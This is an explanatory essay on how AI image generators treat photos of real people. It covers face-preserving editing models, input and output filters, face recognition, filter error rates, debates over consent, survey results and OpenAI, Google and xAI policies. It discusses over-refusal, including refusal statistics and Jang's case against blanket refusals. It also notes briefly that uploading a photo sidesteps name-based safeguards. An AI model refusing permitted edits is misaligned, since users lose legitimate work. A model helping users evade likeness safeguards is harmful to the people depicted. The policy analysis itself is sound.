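# How AI image generators should treat photos of identifiable real people

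## What a generator does with a photo of a person

An image-conditioned generator is an AI model that produces a new image or video from one or more input images and, usually, a text instruction. In a chat assistant or phone app, the user uploads a photo, types a sentence and gets back a changed version. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible edits into 21 kinds, including removing an object, retouching a portrait, changing a pose and putting the same person in front of a new background. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people now make 4 billion images a week with its models alone, though that count includes images made from text without a photo.

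When the photo shows a real person, the user gains some power over how that person appears. The person may be the user, a friend who asked for the edit, or someone who takes no part in the exchange, such as a colleague, a former partner, a schoolchild or a president. Ethics, law and company policy all bear on how a generator should behave in these cases, but any answer is limited in practice by what software can find out from a photo.

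### How a face gets from the photo into the new image

Many generators start from random noise, like television static, and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the text remains. OpenAI describes its video model Sora this way in the *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the model's risks and safeguards.

Adding a photo changes what guides those steps. Software first encodes the photo as lists of numbers that the model can process. *WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent, describes one such design, which uses two encoders for each photo. One captures content, such as objects, layout and any written words, and the other compresses the image but keeps the fine visual detail. Both sets of numbers go into one sequence with the user's instruction and the noisy draft of the new image. At every layer, the network can use the rest of the sequence as it processes the draft. The same model makes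 a picture from text if the sequence contains no photo, and edits if it contains one or more.

Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, put the goal as a formula. Their model learns p(x | y, c), the probability of a new image x given a photo y, which may be absent, and an instruction c. They trained it on millions of examples that link a photo and an instruction to the image that should result. (The other common design, as *VIBE* (2026) describes it, stacks the photo's numbers directly onto those of the draft. Batifol and colleagues tried that too and found it worse in early experiments.)

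In the formula, a face is part of y just as the curtains behind it are. It appears in x presumably because the training examples mostly keep whatever the instruction doesn't change. One demonstration in the FLUX.1 Kontext paper starts with a photo of a woman with something covering her face. The first instruction removes the object, the second has her taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, and the third covers the scene in snow. She is still the same woman after all three edits, and the model does not need her name to keep her likeness.

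The likeness does degrade a little over repeated edits. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, point out that current models work out the face afresh from the supplied photo at each request, so errors can accumulate. The three work for Phota Labs, which sells a remedy for this problem, so their finding that the remedy helps deserves some caution. In a larger test, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran six models through sequences of four edits on celebrity photos and evaluated about a million images. Most of the models preserved more than 70% of facial identity by an automated score. For every 100 instructions, the models also made about 25 changes that nobody had requested, such as a new hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle.

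Developers treat this drift as a defect and work to remove it. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI advertised its September 2026 model as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. So the face is preserved unless something prevents it. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes one tool that does this by masking the face before the photo goes to an outside editing service.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) explain in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that a model can draw a particular person from text alone only if its training data held enough images of that person. Otherwise it tends to blend many faces into an indistinct one. Prompting by name therefore mainly exposes famous people, whose labelled pictures are easy to find in public datasets. For a private person, somebody would first have to train the model further on extra photos. An uploaded photo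 removes that requirement and makes safeguards that work on names much less useful. OpenAI's Sora, for instance, rewrote users' prompts to remove the names of public figures, but a user who uploads a photo can write "put my colleague on a beach" without naming anyone.

### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the stages that exact request would go through in ChatGPT if a user typed it and uploaded a snapshot from the office.

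The first decision comes before any image is made, when the chat model receives the user's request and either declines it or passes it to the image tool. OpenAI also uses a language model to check the request against its policies at this point. A request that breaks the rules is usually refused, but the system can sometimes draw a safe alternative. OpenAI writes in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) that it trained the "thinking" mode of an earlier model to turn a violating request into a safe one and draw that instead. The beach request is unobjectionable and would presumably go through.

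Next, an input check reviews the photo and the prompt. OpenAI analyses the two together and uses a separate model as a monitor, trained in content policy and in judging what a prompt is meant to achieve. Analysing them together matters because each can look harmless alone. An office portrait is harmless, and so is "swap the suit for swimwear" if the photo shows a shop dummy. Outside testers of the first Sora had already warned OpenAI that users might turn innocuous uploads into prohibited content.

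OpenAI also searched every upload to Sora for child sexual abuse material. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways of doing this. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have already identified and verified. A classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image belongs in the same category. Like the classifier, almost all of a generator's other safeguards for photos of people rely on educated guesses.

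The generator runs next and can have its own restrictions. Batifol and colleagues report safety training meant to stop FLUX.1 Kontext from producing non-consensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexualised images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In the beach case, the generator also has to fill in what the colleague is wearing, because the user didn't specify it.

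An output monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it and blocks it if it violates policy. One reason for this check is that an acceptable photo and an acceptable instruction can still produce an image of a colleague in a bikini. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the company, but an input check can't inspect the image because it runs before the image is generated.

The last stage comes after delivery. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI mentions broader offline monitoring, but it mentions suspending accounts only in connection with biological misuse. Its Sora card was more general. People could report videos, staff and software would monitor patterns of use, and the company could remove videos and penalise users. OpenAI has since announced escalating sanctions for attempts to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases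 Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Reviewing an account can also reveal patterns that a check on a single request would miss. Forty beach pictures of the same female colleague in a week may be cause for concern, even though one would mean little.

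All of these stages belong to a hosted service. Some capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Ren and colleagues list Stable Diffusion, FLUX2 and Qwen-Image as examples. The only safeguard certain to come with the download is what the developer trained into the model.

### Four questions about the person in the photo

Applying any company's rule on photos of people may require knowing whether the person is real, who they are, whether they are a child, and whether they have consented. Software that analyses pixels can help determine the first three, but it cannot determine consent.

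An image's pixels can show whether it looks like a photograph of a human being, which is slightly different from whether the person is real. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it restricted uploads featuring a "photorealistic person", according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. That wording covers portraits of people who do not exist, which another generator may have made, but not a pencil sketch of a colleague whom everyone in the office would recognise. Photorealism is therefore an imperfect test of whether a person is real, though wrongly protecting an invented face does little harm.

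The pixels in a photo help identify a person only if the generator can compare them with something, such as a stored photo or whatever the model retained about celebrities from its training data. The user's description of the person is also evidence, but a claim such as "this is my colleague" may be untrue.

Age leaves visible traces, so it can be estimated from a face, with an error that later tests have measured. But the rules usually depend on date of birth, and a photo cannot show whether someone turned eighteen last month or will do so next month.

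No image classifier, however accurate, can tell from a photo whether the person in it consented to an edit. Suppose two colleagues who look alike are photographed in the same chair. One asked for the beach picture as a joke for her leaving party, and the other would be appalled by it. The two files could be practically identical, but the right response to them differs. A smile shows at best that someone was happy to pose for the original photo. Consent also applies only to a particular use, so the woman who wanted the beach picture may not have wanted to be shown in swimwear.

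Evidence of consent has to come from outside the image. The simplest kind is an attestation, the user's own statement that the people in the photo have agreed. OpenAI required one for uploads to Sora, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026). An attestation puts responsibility on the user but gives the company no independent way to verify it.

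The questions also depend on one another. Suppose the colleague had told the company in advance that nobody may edit her picture. To honour that, the service would have to use face recognition to compare uploaded faces with hers and those of everyone else who had objected, including the faces of people who never asked to be checked.

### What face analysis can do

People often use "facial recognition" to refer to four separate techniques. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, but not whose it is. Face verification compares one face with one stored face to decide whether they belong to the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Face identification compares one face with a gallery of many people's faces to find out whose it is. Age estimation predicts from a face how old someone is, or whether they are under a given age, and needs no stored photo of that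 person.

Nair and colleagues scored their edited celebrities with a typical chain of these tools. A detector located the face, and a second network turned it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photos of the same person. They compared two embeddings by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point the same way. To get a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Ren and colleagues average the embeddings of several photos of a person and count a new image as a match when its cosine similarity to that average reaches a threshold τ. Identification repeats the comparison for each entry in the gallery, so each added person creates another chance of a false match.

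A service can use embeddings without learning anyone's name. Batifol and colleagues compared the face before and after an edit only to measure how much it had changed. A safeguard could use the same comparison to detect when an uploaded face has been preserved in the output.

A person's likeness includes anything in an image that lets others recognise them, not only their face. Bariach and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the rapper Cardi B by a man who alleged that her album art showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court left it to a jury to decide whether he was identifiable. Ren and colleagues add that people may not see a likeness even when the similarity score is high, so they had the subjects, or people who know them, judge the images. The colleague's friends might recognise her from her coat and the way she stands, even in a picture where a face detector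 finds no face.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

All these types of filter usually score each case and flag those above a threshold. It takes several numbers to describe how well this works, and an invented example shows how they are related.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests to edit photos of people, and 100 of them are for a sexualised image. The base rate (the share of requests that the filter should catch) is 1%. If the filter flags 90 of those 100, its recall (the share of the requests it should catch that it does catch) is 90%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests, its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags) is 2%. Its precision (the share of flagged requests it was right to flag) is then 90 out of 288, or only 31%. If the service refuses everything the filter flags, more than two thirds of its refusals are over-refusals, which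 are refusals of requests that its own rules allow.

With a higher threshold, the filter flags fewer requests, and might now catch 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 50 of the rest. Precision would rise to 58%, but the filter would miss 30 sexualised requests instead of 10. Choosing between those outcomes means weighing harm to the people depicted against inconvenience to users, and there is no formula for doing that. OpenAI set stricter thresholds in Sora for uploaded images than for text prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to publish performance figures partly because organisations that use a classifier need those figures to decide where to set the threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer.

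The base rate has a larger effect than most people expect. For recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are sexualised, the first filter's precision falls to about 4%, even though its recall is still 90% and its false positive rate is still 2%. On a collection in which half the requests are sexualised, the same filter has a precision of 98%.

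Published precision figures mean little without the mix of cases behind them. For Sora's filter against deceptive election content, OpenAI reported a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, measured on about 500 synthetic prompts. The recall may hold in real use if real attempts resemble the synthetic ones, but the precision will hold only if deceptive requests are also as common among real users as they were in the test, which is unlikely. A comparison on real uploads is more informative. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. With recall roughly unchanged and almost half as many flags, precision nearly doubles, whatever the base rate.

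## Arguments and surveys about what a photo permits

Nobody can count a filter's mistakes without first deciding which edits it should catch. Nearly everyone accepts a user brightening a picture from her sister's wedding and objects to a user undressing a schoolchild in a photo. For edits between these extremes, much of the disagreement is about whether the user should have to justify the edit or the company should have to justify refusing it.

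### Three positions

*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, describes the company's move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Jang published it in March 2025, the week ChatGPT gained its GPT-4o image generator.

She thought that employees of an AI lab should not decide what other people may create, and that they are bad at guessing what people will want, since every launch had brought uses that nobody at OpenAI had foreseen. What refusals prevent is easy to overlook, because the pictures never get made. She distrusted the question of whether better memes are worth the offence some of them might cause, because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a worst case that may never happen. Two of her examples are edits to photos of people that the model used to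 refuse, "make this person heavier" and "make this person's eyes look more Asian". Those refusals implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive.

Jang's argument is persuasive about over-refusal, but it offers less to the person in the photo, who carries most of the risk and may get none of the pleasure. Her main concession to people who dislike being depicted was an opt-out list, which helps only those who know about it. The list was open to anyone the models could draw, so that OpenAI would not have to decide who was "important enough". In an April 2025 commentary, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The Decoder, in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, suspected that OpenAI also changed its rules because a competitor's model, Grok 3, placed almost no limits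 on images and because American opinion was turning against content moderation. Those pressures may explain the timing, but they don't make Jang's reasons wrong.

Performers' and privacy groups argue that whoever uses a person's likeness should get consent first. They made this argument most plainly in July 2026, when Meta's Muse Image let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI pictures unless that person had opted out. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* collected the reactions. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" before any third party uses a person's name, image, likeness or voice. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out.

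The best argument for requiring consent is that people who don't object may not know their likeness was used, since Meta did not notify them. A consent rule also removes the need to predict harm, because an unwanted picture breaks the rule whether it is cruel or flattering. The idea appeals to people across political lines. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tutor (2026), in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, took the public anger as a sign that consent matters outside sexual images too.

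CAA has a business interest here, since its clients earn money from their faces. The larger problem is that its wording is too broad. If nobody may use anyone's image without documented consent, a cartoonist would need the president's documented consent to draw the president. Tutor also notes that people have long been able to manipulate photos in Photoshop, yet there is no public debate about regulating it. She answers that manipulating photos with AI is far cheaper and takes far less skill. That is true, but it is an argument about the amount of harm, not about consent.

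The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, suggests a third test. It explains how a photo can be public without being free for every use. People share information in a particular setting, which has norms about whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A doctor who tells a patient's employer about an illness the patient disclosed in confidence breaks such a norm. Similarly, a holiday snapshot sent to friends is for them to look at, laugh at and perhaps decorate, and a stranger who puts it in an advertisement has gone beyond that.

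Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity has to be extended to cover edited photos. It concerns flows of information, and a scene that never happened isn't information about anybody, although the likeness in it is real. Brigham and colleagues extended it in *Violation of my body* (2024), using the theory to construct 18 survey scenarios about deepfakes, some sexual and some not. Another objection is that the theory favours existing habits, and people have few habits yet for a tool this new. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default but lets a new practice displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A more basic problem for a generator is that a photo file rarely shows who sent it to whom, or on what terms.

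### Harm from making, sharing and deceiving

How strict a generator needs to be depends partly on when the harm occurs. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups:

- damage to reputation, and the loss of work or money that can follow
- sexual harm
- child sexual abuse imagery
- threats to security, such as fraud and extortion
- misrepresentation of a person's looks or culture
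- misinformation, and the wider doubt it casts on genuine pictures
- "illocutionary" harm, in which someone has to speak up to deny a thing that never happened

They argue that most of these harms begin only when somebody distributes the image. A user who makes a misleading picture of a politician and looks at it alone knows it is fake, and no one else has seen it.

Sexual images are the main exception. Bariach and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who hold that making such an image already wrongs the person in it, even if the body is not hers, because it exploits her sexual identity for someone else's gratification. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) summarises a difficulty for this view that Carl Öhman calls the pervert's dilemma. Making a sexual deepfake in private seems comparable to having a private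 sexual fantasy, which few people condemn, so it is hard to say what makes it wrong. Öhman answers that nobody should judge the practice in isolation from gender inequality and violence against women. A more practical answer is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, can leak.

The harm done by deceiving viewers is separate from the harm done by sharing a picture. A fake photo of a candidate taking a bribe does most of its damage through viewers who believe it, so a clear label would prevent much of the harm. A label does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, since they may already know that an app made it. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace in which respondents judged sexual deepfakes highly harmful even when they carried a label. Extortion is a third kind of harm, because the threat works before the picture is shared.

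A company that runs a generator is usually involved only when the image is made. Bariach and colleagues conclude that the harms of making an image can be prevented only at that stage or earlier, by those who collect the data, build the model or run the service. They would leave social media platforms to deal with many of the harms of sharing. That seems reasonable for a public post, which a platform can label or remove, but less so for a picture sent to a private group chat.

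### The same five requests

The table compares the positions by listing the answer each would most naturally lead to for particular requests. It takes the consent position literally.

| Request | Allow unless harm is likely | Require prior agreement | Follow the norms under which the photo was shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a grandparent's portrait | Allow | Ask her, or refuse if she has died | Allow for the family |
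| Remove a stranger from a holiday photo | Allow | Allow, since the likeness disappears | Allow |
| Satirise a head of government | Allow, unless viewers would take it for news | Refuse | Allow if it concerns public conduct |
| Place an ex-partner in an embarrassing scene | Depends on the harm predicted | Refuse | Refuse |
| Undress anyone | Refuse | Refuse without that person's agreement | Refuse |

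A literal consent rule is hardest to defend in the grandparent's case. If she has died, the rule forbids a repair that almost any family would welcome, unless relatives may consent on her behalf. People already edit such photos as a way of remembering. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), participants in Sydney chose meaningful photos from about one, five and ten years earlier, each showing at least one identifiable person, and edited them with a version of FLUX.1 Kontext.

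The main risk in restoring a photo is inaccuracy. If the print is torn across the mouth, the generator has to invent one, and it may also make the rest of the face more attractive. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, a man used an AI platform to add a dalmatian to a photo of the writer, and the new picture also gave her a beaming smile, straight white teeth and higher cheekbones. Bariach and colleagues would count that as misrepresentation, and they warn that models may push faces towards stereotypically white ideals of attractiveness. The generator should still restore the family's photo, but without changing the undamaged parts of the grandmother's face.

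Removing a stranger from a photo usually protects that person, because their likeness is no longer shared. *Imago Obscura* (2025) describes a tool that points out privacy risks in photos before people share them. One participant was struck that it had picked out cashiers and workers in the background, and others began to think about whether the people in their pictures would want to appear. Participants accepted AI-generated replacements only when these looked realistic. But a realistic removal can also mislead, for example by taking a colleague out of the only photo showing who attended a meeting. Software can't easily distinguish that edit from the harmless removal of a passer-by from a beach photo.

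A head of government would rarely agree in writing to a caricature, so a consent rule without exceptions lets the target block it. A harm-based rule has more trouble with realistic images. Satire works only if viewers recognise the person, but they don't have to believe the scene. A photorealistic picture of a prime minister in handcuffs might deceive viewers, while a picture of one riding a giant snail would not. Bariach and colleagues discuss the fake photos of Donald Trump's arrest, which appeared around the time of his real indictment, and argue that a watermark could have shown viewers that the event never took place.

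The ex-partner case divides the positions most. Suppose a man uploads a photo of a woman he used to date and asks for an image of her slumped drunk on a park bench. Contextual integrity gives the clearest account of why this is wrong. She let him take the picture as her partner, and he is now using it against her. But the generator has only the photo and the request, and the same request could come from her best friend, who wants to make her a silly birthday card. A rule that permits edits unless harm is likely will probably allow both requests, unless the user's wording reveals the motive. A rule that requires consent either blocks both or accepts each user's word that she agreed, in which case an ex-partner who is willing to lie gets his picture. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding whether it is worse to allow harmful edits or to block harmless ones, and most people would probably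 decide differently for a drunken scene than for adding a party hat.

All three positions reject undressing someone in a photo without their agreement, but their holders could still disagree about an adult who wants such a picture of herself. In practice, the service can seldom confirm that she is the person in the photo, and a mistaken refusal harms her far less than a mistaken approval would harm someone else. A child's agreement would not count. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that an image produced without new physical abuse can still victimise real children, either because someone edited an ordinary photo of a child or because the model learned from abuse material.

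### Public figures, the dead and the briefly famous

The usual argument for a looser rule on public figures is that other people need to use their images. Citizens mock those who govern them, journalists illustrate the news, and teachers recreate scenes from history. Politicians have also sought a public role, and they can respond publicly more easily than most people. Jang acknowledged that news and satire can be hard to tell apart and can conflict with the interests of the person depicted.

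The case for a stricter rule is equally good. Bariach and colleagues note that fraudsters put celebrities' faces on dubious products because the faces are familiar. A fake picture of a candidate can spread widely just before a vote and leave little time for a denial. Bariach and colleagues also describe a manipulated image that put the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi in a hijab during a period of tension between Buddhists and Muslims. The image was dangerous even though it contained no nudity or violence, and a reviewer who knew nothing about Burma would have seen only a woman in a headscarf.

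Political deepfakes worry voters. Cooke (2026) reported polling by the British think tank Demos in which Trump was the most commonly named subject of political deepfakes (45%), followed by Keir Starmer (36%). But 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake, and 43% were not confident they could spot one, compared with 38% who were. People who can't reliably recognise deepfakes can't accurately report how many they have seen, so these figures are better evidence of worry than of exposure.

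The arguments for looser and stricter rules for public figures are mostly about different pictures. Fame is a reason to let people ridicule what someone does in public, but not to permit a fake endorsement. It has no bearing on pictures that undress someone, because famous people have the same interest as anyone else in not being shown that way. A public-figure exception that loosened or tightened every rule would therefore get some of these pictures wrong. It makes more sense to loosen the rule for obvious satire and commentary and tighten it for realistic scenes that viewers might act on.

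Someone also has to decide who counts as public. A woman whose argument with a waiter goes viral is widely recognisable for a week, but she didn't seek office and has no press team. Bariach and colleagues point out that private people often have to deny fakes by asking platforms to remove them, which is slow. There is a fairly strong case for letting people joke about the argument while it is in the news, but the case for placing her in unrelated scenes is weak from the start and gets weaker as the public forgets her. A fixed list of famous people would probably leave her out in the first week or keep her long after her fame had gone.

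Dead people can't consent to the use of their likeness or be embarrassed by it, but their families can be embarrassed. Bariach and colleagues trace disputes over likeness back to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. In YouGov's April 2026 poll (*AI Usage poll results*, 2026), 55% of American adults called it unacceptable for filmmakers to re-create dead actors with AI, and 20% called it acceptable. Opinion on de-aging an actor was almost evenly divided, with 41% against and 39% in favour. The gap may be because a living actor can agree to look younger, though some respondents may have been thinking of the work that living actors would lose. The dead actor and the grandmother have equally little say, but the requests differ in who makes them and why, and contextual integrity handles those differences better than either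 of the other positions. It also suggests relaxing the rule over time, since nobody is still mourning someone like Napoleon.

### What people say they object to

The most detailed surveys concern sexual deepfakes. Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States how they would feel if someone made a deepfake of them without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making one and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of seeking such content out. Answers also varied with the imagined creator's relationship to the respondent, as contextual integrity would predict. The sample is small, but the question has an advantage over most others because it asks respondents to imagine being the person depicted.

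Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. They first explained that AI can put other people's faces on pornographic actors, which 28% of respondents already knew at least a little about. Respondents then rated a series of acts on a five-point scale from −2 (the law should certainly not punish this) to 2 (the law should certainly punish this). Every act, including making such a video, averaged above zero in every country. Sharing a video of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and paying someone to make it scored 0.33 higher than making it oneself. Filming or photographing a real person without consent scored 0.56 higher than making a deepfake.

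The researchers had expected people to be more lenient when the target was a celebrity. People were more lenient by only 0.03 points, both about viewing the video and about paying someone to make it. The sample was large enough to make this difference statistically detectable, but it has almost no practical significance. The survey therefore doesn't support a looser rule for sexual images of celebrities.

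In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents considered sexual deepfakes of intimate partners more unacceptable than those of celebrities, and images meant for distribution more unacceptable than images for personal use. The first result is compatible with Umbach and colleagues' finding, because they compared celebrities with "ordinary people" and asked about the criminal law, while Henry and colleagues compared celebrities with partners and asked what was acceptable. People may well think a partner's betrayal makes the act worse without thinking the law should treat it differently.

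Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. While 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought that other crimes, such as phone theft, do more harm. Around a quarter accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes without the depicted person's consent. This figure would be more informative if it separated those who approve from those who have no opinion.

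In *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, Fowler reports on a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nearly one in five had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had. According to Common Sense Media, which published the same research, 82% of those who had seen AI-generated pornography wanted it to be illegal to create it without consent. But 23% believed that AI nudes are less harmful than real ones.

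Survey questions about non-sexual edits are fewer and less specific. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* reports that in 2025, 53% of respondents strongly agreed, another 30% agreed and 7% disagreed that individuals should be protected from "unauthorized use of their voice and visual likeness" in AI replicas. The result shows broad support for the principle of consent, but the word "unauthorized" accounts for some of the agreement, and respondents did not have to weigh protection against uses such as satire or a family album. Gallup found that Americans are more accepting of AI that helps businesses create advertisements than of AI that replaces real people's images and voices in them.

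YouGov asked 1,082 American adults what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, showing each respondent ten of fifteen items. Among respondents, 88% opposed sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent, and 76% opposed images of real adults in underwear, lingerie or bikinis. For "realistic images of public figures", 59% were opposed and 21% in favour. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* found stricter views in Britain, where 87% opposed undressed images of adults and 72% opposed realistic images of public figures. YouGov ran that survey during a public row over Grok's edits of women's photos, which may have hardened opinion.

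In the American poll, 77% said AI tools should not identify private individuals in images without their consent. This complicates enforcement, because honouring private people's objections requires face recognition. The public apparently wants the protection but dislikes the most direct way of providing it, although respondents may have imagined a stranger looking up names rather than a company checking a list of people who had asked for help.

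Surveys can settle some factual disputes. They show, for example, that people object to sexual deepfakes even when the images don't spread. Survey answers matter even more for contextual integrity, because applying the theory requires knowing what people expect when they share a photo. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the person in the picture, and a majority's distaste is a poor reason to forbid satire. The wording of survey questions also limits what a developer can learn from the answers. "Realistic images of public figures" covers a fake endorsement, a scene for a history lesson and a picture of the prime minister riding a snail. Someone who answered "should not be allowed" may have been thinking only of the endorsement, but a company that turned that answer into a rule would refuse all three.

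## What companies' published rules allow

DALL·E 3, the image model OpenAI released in 2023, had safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure, whether for a history lesson or a fake endorsement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the company gave up that approach for ChatGPT's images in March 2025. Its rules on photos of people are now more detailed, but they aren't all consistent. Some of the inconsistencies exist because OpenAI changed its mind. The rest arise because it writes separate rules for its users, its model and the software around the model, and these don't always match.

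### Policies, specifications and filters

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a service. The company can suspend users who break them, but the policy does not stop the generator from making a prohibited image. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond to requests, and the developer trains the model to follow it. A filter is software that blocks a request, an upload or a finished image, as ChatGPT's input and output checks do.

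A company may want to stop users from making pictures of a colleague in swimwear without her consent. It can forbid this in its usage policy, train the model to decline such requests, or block every picture that puts a real person in swimwear. Only the usage policy can make the rule depend on her consent, because the user may know whether she gave it, but that information isn't available to the software.

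OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, covers "the model, not the entire product", according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Usage policies, monitoring and enforcement apply on top of it. The Spec partly describes behaviour OpenAI is still working towards. The company usually tries to write it as much as three months ahead of what its models do, so a sentence in the Spec is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves today.

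The Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. In the October 2025 version, users and outside developers cannot override the limits on erotica and on depictions of non-consensual sex (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI was considering an adult mode at the time, but ruled out sexual deepfakes in advance. The rule against insulting individuals is only a default, which users can override. In one example, a professor asks the model to make fun of him for being short and balding, and OpenAI wants the model to do it. By the same logic, he could presumably upload his photo and ask for a cruel caricature.

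The passage in OpenAI's rules closest to photo editing covers material that users supply. The model should assume that the user has the right to provide the material and should carry out limited transformations of it, such as translating or reformatting. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wants the model to comply, although nobody has asked the alumni for permission. It reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a transformed copy.

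This reasoning suits a directory better than a photograph, because a man with a snapshot of his former partner does not already have a picture of her drunk on a park bench. OpenAI tells the model not to add new disallowed content during a transformation, which rules out undressing her. But the bench picture contains nothing forbidden in itself. It is objectionable because she would hate it. In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A model that applied both instructions to photos would not question the man's right to use the picture or ask why he wanted it.

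OpenAI says this is because the model often has too little context to judge whether a user has the necessary rights. It leaves unauthorised content to the rest of the system, which can block particular requests, watch for unusual activity and respond to reports. This approach is reasonable if another part of the system does consider consent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes in the August 2026 update concern teenagers and false premises rather than pictures of real people.

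The Spec's privacy rule is a better guide to public figures. If a user asks for a mayor's contact details, the model should give her office number but not her personal mobile number. The exception covers only her public role. Applied to pictures, it would allow a cartoon about her budget but not a realistic picture of her in the shower.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid users from using the company's image features to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, also forbid using a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

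The usage policies appear to allow the picture of the prime minister on the giant snail, because nobody would take it for a real event, but the service terms require the prime minister's express consent. A realistic picture of a colleague on a beach needs her consent under both documents, because somebody might believe she had been there. The usage policies come close to a rule that permits edits unless harm is likely, with deception as the harm. The service terms amount to the literal consent rule, which would forbid restoring the dead grandmother's portrait. Users have to comply with both documents, so on paper the stricter wording applies.

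Other parts of the usage policies restrict edits whether or not the person agrees to be depicted. OpenAI bans harassment, defamation, impersonation and political campaigning, so a campaign may not use ChatGPT to make a picture of its opponent. Its service terms also forbid using the image features to identify people. A user therefore may not upload a stranger's photo to find out who she is, even to ask her permission.

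Google's formal rules are mostly about harmful content. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery or relates to child sexual abuse. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewritten policy named intimate imagery explicitly but added no new rule and didn't change enforcement. A help page with almost the same title, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, is broader. It lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of the misuse that Google's automated systems and human reviewers look for. That phrase has no exception for obvious fantasy, so the snail example could count as misuse at Google too.

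xAI, the company behind Grok, publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In the policy that took effect in August 2026, SpaceXSI (2026) lists harmful results and has no general requirement of consent. Users may not undress real people or otherwise put them in an intimate or sexual context, deceptively impersonate them, depict them pornographically, defame them or show them in a "false light", roughly meaning a misleading portrayal. Anything else is open to a user who has a photo of a stranger. In the January 2025 version, xAI had banned violations of privacy without giving examples, and pornographic likenesses in a separate item. Undressing now comes first among the examples of a privacy violation.

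The table sets out the main rules at the three companies.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real people | Allowed with consent | Misuse if the person has not consented | Allowed unless the result is sexual, deceptive, defamatory or in a false light |
| Form of consent | "Express consent" in the service terms; usage policies require consent only where viewers could be misled | "Explicit consent" in the complaint procedure | No general requirement |
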